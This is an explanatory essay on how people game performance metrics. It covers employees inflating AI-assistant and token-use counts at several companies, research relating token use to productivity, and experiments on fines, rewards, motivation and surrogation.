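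The study's other figures are consistent with this. Each additional repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales, so 28 fewer such queries would correspond to a gain of 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimated effect. Either the lower target helped mainly in some other way, or its true effect was near the bottom of the range.

The study also does not show which target is best. A company that had started with a target of 100 might have had less gaming, or fewer people might have tried the assistant. Because the researchers saw only the queries, they do not know whether employees used the answers.

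### Leaderboards without prizes

Employees at the Chinese company could lose money if they missed the target. Staff at two American technology companies inflated their AI use to climb unofficial rankings that offered no prize.

An employee of Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It tracked the tokens used by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Some employees left AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, running for hours to raise their token counts.

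The leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens over 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Munis calculated that this user's tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

The leaderboard closed in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it. A notice to users gave the leak of its data as the reason and did not mention waste. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. The company also had an official dashboard of token use, intended for software engineers.

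A group of Amazon employees created KiroRank, which ranked colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for writing software. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, drawing on a report in the *Financial Times*, describes how some staff gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to improve their rank. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told employees that the ranking had begun with good intentions but had cost Amazon money, and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*.

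KiroRank created a different incentive from Amazon's official target, which was for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. A developer can meet a weekly target with a single query, and further queries don't count towards it. In a ranking, employees always have a reason to use more because anyone can be overtaken. If every employee doubles their token use, the company's bill doubles but nobody's rank changes. As with LIBOR, the people who ran the system and those who took part in it did not bear the cost.

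Some employees inflated their AI use because they enjoyed the competition. But a scheme with no formal reward may still affect careers, or employees may think it does. The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that token counts officially played no part in Amazon's performance reviews, yet one employee said, "Managers are looking at it." Another spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. At Meta, the head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. It is hard to tell in such cases whether employees are seeking status or fear for their careers, though Schweitzer's laboratory experiment suggests that people may cheat to reach a goal even when they are paid nothing for reaching it.

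None of these reports shows how many employees took part or what share of the tokens they wasted. The evidence is mostly anonymous remarks to journalists, though Treadwell's message confirms that Amazon's managers thought the problem was serious enough to act on.

### What a token count measures

A token count may be a poor guide to how much someone produces, even if nobody games it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tested this at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers and had no target for AI use. Over five weeks, they compared the number of tokens each of 404 engineers used with that engineer's commits, which are changes to code saved in a shared record.

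In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 per cent more commits. For an engineer who normally makes ten commits a week, using ten times as many tokens would be associated with 13 or 14 commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was at least 39 times the 10th.

Engineers can raise their token counts without receiving much more code, partly because the count includes what they send to the AI as well as what it produces. In a long session, the software sends earlier material again with each new request, so an engineer can run up a large count by continuing one session. The typical request at JetBrains contained about 400 times as many tokens as the reply.

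Commits are an imperfect measure too. They leave out design, research and code review, and an engineer can split one change into several commits. The researchers checked whether this imprecision explained the weak relationship between commits and token use. They first estimated that a week with twice as many commits used about 20 per cent more tokens. Correcting for the imprecision raised the estimate to about 40 per cent, still far below the 100 per cent expected if token use rose in proportion to commits.

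Employees who use many tokens but make few commits may also be doing useful work. In a separate, anonymous survey, JetBrains staff in technical roles evaluated the AI agents they had used that week. In 89 per cent of these evaluations, they had used the agent for something besides writing code, such as analysing data or planning. Most said it had saved them time, typically about ten hours that week. These are the employees' own estimates, and JetBrains sells AI tools.

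A token count credits employees for heavy AI use but leaves out the time colleagues spend dealing with the output. Of the 299 JetBrains employees who answered a question on this, 55 per cent said they had dealt with colleagues' work that they suspected AI had produced. Respondents spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on such work. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that colleagues then have to sort out.

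The JetBrains engineers chose how much to use AI, so the results do not show what would happen if an employer pushed them to use more. The results still cast doubt on using token counts to compare employees. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That engineer may have been exceptional before using AI, and a single case is weak evidence of what another engineer would achieve with the same budget.

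Instead of setting targets for AI use, employers can reward results. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents attempted tasks under instructions either to use as many tokens as possible or to reach correct results at the lowest cost. The second set of instructions greatly reduced the cost and slightly improved the results. This shows that extra tokens can be pure waste, but the agents were following instructions, so the simulation cannot show how employees would respond to a bonus.

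Targets for output also have problems. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on a company that required engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. The number rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, just past the target, while spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. The engineers may have done twice as much valuable work, or some may have split their work into smaller changes.

### Why companies keep counting

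The case for pushing people to use AI is that many will not try it otherwise. Gil Luria, a technology analyst interviewed in Roytburg's (2026) *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, thought that most people do not change how they work without an incentive, but he also warned that employees will use a resource more if they are told that using it brings success. The Chinese company's experience supports both points, since few employees tried its assistant until they had to, and many then padded their totals.

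Suppose an assistant takes ten hours to learn and then saves an hour a week. An employee who keeps using it recovers that time in ten weeks, but one who doubts the benefit may never start. A temporary requirement to use it could get that person through the first ten hours. It would not help someone whose work the assistant cannot improve, and the employer may not know in advance who that is. This is a stronger argument for a modest target for trying AI than for a ranking of the heaviest users, who have already learned to use it.

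Some employers also have a commercial interest in high figures for AI use. Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the technology they urge their staff to use. Like the authorities in Goodhart's account of monetary targets, they may have less reason to question a figure that makes them look good.

Amazon's managers knew that targets could be gamed. An internal document refers to Goodhart's law but also tells teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets", according to People Matters. The company uses an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees use AI, according to Perloff's *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*. It has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which reflects how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. This measure is closer to the goal than a token count, but an engineer could still raise it by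 using AI for small changes that are quicker to make by hand.

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, introduced by Terkowitz (2026). Its senior engineers wrote that they preferred to judge people by long-term outcomes, but that these can take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon had therefore sometimes counted tokens, use of AI tools or changes to code. The senior engineers called these measures "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex.

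Even so, the memo kept the measures. It said that the counts "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and would continue to do so for some time, because the teams that had embraced AI most were delivering more. This correlation does not show that more AI use would improve a particular team's work, since the best teams may also be the quickest to adopt new tools. Goodhart's law also gives a reason to expect the correlation to weaken if engineers start to aim for the counts.

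The memo advises managers to use the counts as a reason to ask questions. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that managers should look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they use it so little, and at teams around the 90th to check that their delivery has also risen. Checking delivery could expose tokenmaxxing, which a ranking rewards. Engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should explain why, and the memo calls this "a finding, not a failing". Employees at the Chinese company could not offer such an explanation, because the rule treated someone with no use for the assistant the same as someone who had never tried it.

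However, the memo also says it is appropriate for engineers to consider these counts, with care, when thinking about their careers. The counts may therefore change how engineers work even if no reward depends on them, as Ridgway warned. Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether the counts affect formal reviews or promotions, so engineers still have to guess whether a low count will harm them.

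## Experiments on whether rewards change what people value

An employee who uses an AI assistant only to meet a quota may come to value it and keep using it after the quota ends, or may stop right away. Psychologists say that people internalise a goal when they take it on as their own. If rewards helped employees internalise a goal, an organisation could eventually stop monitoring the measure. But a reward or penalty may instead weaken people's existing reasons for doing something, an effect called crowding out.

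### From pressure to conviction

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, which classifies motives by how far people feel that their actions are their own. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for the sake of something else. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argue that extrinsic motivation can range from external control to true self-regulation. A technician might check a boiler for gas leaks for any of these reasons:

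| Type of motivation | The technician's reason |
|---|---|
| External | The landlord deducts pay for a missed check |
| Introjected | Missing a check would make the technician feel guilty |
| Identified | The technician believes that the check matters for tenants' safety |
| Integrated | Protecting people fits everything else the technician cares about |
| Intrinsic | The technician enjoys tracking down faults |

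External and introjected motives count as controlled, and the other three as autonomous. Deci and Ryan (2008) argue that whether motivation is autonomous or controlled generally matters more than how much of it a person has.

Internalisation is the move from external to integrated motivation. It is separate from enjoyment, since a technician can care deeply about safe homes and still find the checks dull. *Brick by Brick* (Ryan and Deci, 2019) describes how the theory covers the two in separate parts. Experiments that measure whether payment makes a puzzle or game less enjoyable therefore provide little evidence about whether employees come to share an employer's goal.

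People can work hard towards a goal without having internalised it. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a student who worked hard without being directly forced to, but did so dutifully and did not feel that she was studying for herself. A better test of internalisation would be to give randomly chosen technicians a bonus for safety checks and later withdraw it. If they then did more checks than colleagues who had never had the bonus, even when nobody was watching, they might have internalised the goal. Researchers would also need to ask them why they did the checks, because habit or guilt could have the same effect. The best-known experiments include only parts of this test.

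### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but their contracts did not specify what would happen if parents came late. If a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child as part of the job. Parents rarely came after 4.30.

The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. The other four centres served as a control group. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

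| Average late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall after the fine ended. They rose at all six centres that introduced it, so one unusual centre does not explain the average. Most parents still came on time. The centres with the fine had about 34 children each, so if every child attended five days a week, the share of pickups that were late rose from about one in 20 to one in ten.

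The fine was small, about what a parent who was half an hour late would have paid a babysitter for that time, since babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

### A price, or a piece of information

According to the best-known explanation, the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's extra time. Before, it was a favour, which considerate people would not take advantage of. Once it had a price, parents felt free to buy as much as was convenient. This would be a case of crowding out, because a payment replaced consideration for the teacher. But it does not easily explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that a further social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", explained the continued lateness.

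They also offered an explanation in which parents are selfish throughout and their values never change. Before the fine, parents did not know whether an owner would respond to frequent lateness by charging a small fee or by excluding the child. Suppose that coming late is worth 20 shekels to a parent, losing the place would cost 1,000, and there is an even chance that the owner would exclude the child. Being late too often then has an expected cost of at least 500 shekels. If the owner responds to lateness with a fine of 10 shekels, the parent concludes that she is lenient. Each late pickup now brings a net gain of 10 shekels, and 20 after she drops the fine.

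This second explanation accounts for the rise in lateness and its persistence without assuming an extra norm. Parents may also have influenced one another, since a teacher who is already staying late with one child loses little by staying with two. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either of their main explanations. Their experiment is good evidence that a small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, but it does not show that the fine changed what parents valued.

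### Later tests of the fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks and recorded how often each family was late. At the suggestion of the economist Ariel Rubinstein, they also got the managers' consent for him to phone and ask about the study. Lateness again rose at the centres with a fine, and this time it rose clearly further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine also had the largest increases under it. This could be because parents who gained most from extra time bought more of it, but families who had learned that the owner was lenient might behave the same way. The same researchers ran both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

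*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) provides more direct evidence of crowding out from a laboratory experiment. The experimenters paid participants in advance to do a task. Participants who broke the agreement kept their pay but left a partner with extra work. One group could break it without paying anything, a second had to pay their partner a small sum, and a third had to pay in proportion to the extra work.

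On average, all three groups kept the agreement equally often, but individuals reacted differently. Participants who tended to care about other people's results kept it less often when they could pay their partner for breaking it, while more selfish participants kept it more often. In a further version, the money went to the experimenter, so it could not compensate the partner. The participants who cared about others became more likely to keep the agreement. This suggests that a payment makes people less considerate when they can see it as settling what they owe.

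A fine introduced in France reduced lateness. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, or by 40 per cent. They point to three differences from Haifa:

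- The town consulted parents and other people affected before it introduced the fine.
- It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by its financial cost.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

The threat of exclusion fits the information explanation particularly well, because parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. But the appeal to staff's interests could also have protected parents' sense of obligation. The town introduced all these features together and the study had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered, or whether something else reduced lateness. Lateness also started much lower than in Haifa, at about 0.6 per cent of pickups.

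People asked to imagine such a fine tend to say that it would make them more punctual, but their answers may reflect what they think they ought to do more than how they would behave at the end of a working day. Together, these results suggest that a fine can crowd out consideration for others under some conditions, but they do not show that fines generally backfire.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

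A manager who starts out wanting satisfied customers may come to treat a high survey score as if it were customer satisfaction. This is called surrogation. It differs from knowing deceit, such as that of the Wells Fargo bankers who forged signatures to meet cross-selling quotas and knew that the customers had not asked for the accounts. Audits and punishments are less likely to help with surrogation, because the manager isn't hiding anything.

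Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the goal it represents. They drew on the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, such as whether a satisfaction score went up instead of whether customers are more satisfied. As Choi and colleagues predicted, participants whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal were more likely to surrogate than those whose pay depended on several measures of it.

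Using several measures may help because their results sometimes conflict. If customers give the company higher survey scores but fewer of them return, a manager has to think about what each figure is supposed to represent. However, using several measures does not protect against deliberate gaming.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reported a later experiment in which selecting a strategy also reduced surrogation, but merely deliberating about it did not. A company that asks managers for their views and then imposes its own choice may therefore do little to reduce surrogation. The result gives some support to Drucker's idea of letting managers draft their own objectives.

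In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 people recruited online to play the general manager of a city's water-treatment plant. The manager had to cut costs by changing the treatment chemicals, and a consultant had proposed nine options. All met the official limit for microorganisms, but they might lower the quality of the water, which could seriously affect babies, old people and the sick.

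Half the participants received fixed pay of 100,000 units of an experimental currency, worth $5. The others received 20 per cent of the plant's savings, so they earned another $1 for each additional 100,000 units saved. Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the option each participant chose, from one to nine. The average was 6.98 for people on the bonus and 4.56 for people on fixed pay. Telling participants that the city council was rigid about saving money, or that it was flexible and listened to warnings, made no clear difference.

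This experiment probably did not detect surrogation. Participants on the bonus earned more by choosing a cheaper treatment, so they could have understood the risk to residents and taken the money anyway. The plant's savings were also not a measure of safe water. Akinyele accepts that surrogation can be conscious or unconscious, and gives the example of lecturers who raise students' grades because they expect better teaching evaluations. But these lecturers are exploiting a weakness in the measure, so they must know that it differs from good teaching.

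An experimenter could remove the reward before the final decision to test whether people only wanted the reward or had come to value what was rewarded. Suppose a supervisor has spent a year on a bonus for completed repairs and must now choose between two work schedules, with no bonus at stake. One schedule produces more repairs and the other keeps more homes warm. A supervisor who only wanted the bonus has no reason to choose the first schedule, but one who has come to think of repairs as the goal may still choose it.

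According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019), Michael Harris and Bill Tayler found that surrogation, the tendency to replace a strategy with its metrics, is "quite pervasive", and that a metric can cause some surrogation even when no pay depends on it. This agrees with Ridgway's warning about measures kept purely for information.

Careful thought may offer some protection against surrogation. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, scanned the brains of people reading phrases about measures and strategic objectives. Their brains responded to measures somewhat as they do to concrete words, and to objectives as they do to abstract ones. People with more brain activity and slower responses surrogated less. This association does not prove that making managers slow down would change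 their decisions.

### The dispute over motivation

The argument about whether rewards spoil people's interest in a task began with small experiments. In 1971 Deci had 24 students solve puzzles in three sessions, and paid half of them for each puzzle they solved in the middle session. During a break in every session, he left them alone with the puzzles and some magazines. In the last session, the students who had been paid spent less of the break on puzzles than in the first, while the others spent slightly more. Researchers came to use this "free-choice" measure as a test of intrinsic motivation, because nobody asked or paid the students to continue.

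In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 96 such experiments. They concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall and that praise increases it. They found a small negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, simply for doing a task.

In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan analysed 128 experiments and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They expressed the effects in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare results from different tasks.

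| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward for taking part in the task | −0.40 |
| Reward for completing it | −0.36 |
| Reward for performing well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

If results follow a normal distribution, an effect of −0.40 means that about two-thirds of unrewarded people spend longer on the task than the average rewarded person. Rewards had smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was. Tangible rewards also tended to harm children's motivation more than students'.

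The two sides disagreed partly about which experiments to analyse together. Deci and his colleagues objected to combining interesting tasks with dull ones, because rewards cannot reduce interest that people never had. In a 2001 reply, Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce analysed the two kinds of task separately. They found that rewards made people more willing to return to dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they accepted that tangible rewards reduced motivation when people expected them and the rewards depended only loosely on performance. But when rewards depended closely on how well people did, motivation rose or stayed the same.

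The two sides still disagreed about rewards for performing well, which matter most to organisations. Their results depend on how researchers classify each reward and which groups they compare. If people are promised $5 for beating the average, the winners also learn that they are good at the task, which can raise their interest. The losers get neither the money nor the positive feedback. Both sides agreed that praise usually helps and that promising a reward merely for taking part in something enjoyable can do harm.

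People may spend less time on a task after payment ends for reasons other than a loss of interest. Someone who has just earned a dollar for each puzzle may feel cheated when asked to solve more for nothing, or may be tired of puzzles. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to follow people long enough for those feelings to fade.

A small payment can also reduce effort while it is still on offer. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some were also promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including the students promised nothing extra. Suppose a wish to do well gives a student five units of motivation, and any mention of money lowers this to three. A payment that adds one unit leaves four, which is worse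 than no payment, but a payment that adds four leaves seven. On this account, an employer should either pay enough to offset the lost motivation or pay nothing.

In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford published a meta-analysis of how well intrinsic motivation and incentives predict performance, covering 183 samples and more than 200,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people received incentives, though less strongly when the incentives were tied directly to performance. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people may enjoy tasks because they are good at them. But the pattern resembles effort substitution, since employers usually find it easier to measure quantity than quality.

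### What an hour in a laboratory can say about a job

Random assignment makes laboratory experiments good at identifying causes. But participants usually spend an hour or less on a task they did not choose, for a fictional organisation. They have no colleagues to learn from, no career to protect and no repeat customers who might complain.

Some of these differences could make crowding out weaker at work. Employees expect to be paid, so a bonus is less likely than a fine at a day-care centre to turn a favour into a transaction. Employees who dislike the scheme can also leave, and people who like it can join, as happened at Safelite when piece rates attracted faster installers. An experiment with fixed groups cannot detect this. Other differences could make the effects stronger. A manager who sees the same score every week for ten years has far more opportunity to mistake it for the goal than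 someone who reads a two-page case.

The free-choice measure also has no exact equivalent in most jobs, because wages continue. The closest equivalent is work that the employer wants but does not reward, such as the technician's safety checks. In the earlier worked example, the technician did no checks without a reward for them, and the best bonus for repairs raised the net value of the arrangement from 0 to 1/4. Suppose instead that a sense of duty leads the technician to do half a unit of checks. The checks are worth 1/2 and the effort is valued at 1/8, so they add a net 3/8.

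| | Net value |
|---|---|
| No bonus, technician does the checks | 3/8 |
| Bonus, technician still does the checks | 5/8 |
| Bonus crowds out all the checks | 1/4 |

The bonus does more good than harm unless it weakens the technician's sense of duty so much that nearly three-quarters of the checks are lost. An experiment that finds some crowding out therefore does not prove that a bonus is a mistake. The landlord also needs to know how large the effect is and how much the unrewarded work is worth.

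Field data rarely show whether rewards change what people value, because few employers withdraw an incentive and then keep measuring the behaviour it rewarded. The Chinese medical-device company lowered its quota for AI queries but never abolished it, so nobody knows how many employees had come to value the assistant. To find out, the company could have abolished the quota at randomly chosen branches, kept it at the others, and compared how the two groups used the assistant a year later.
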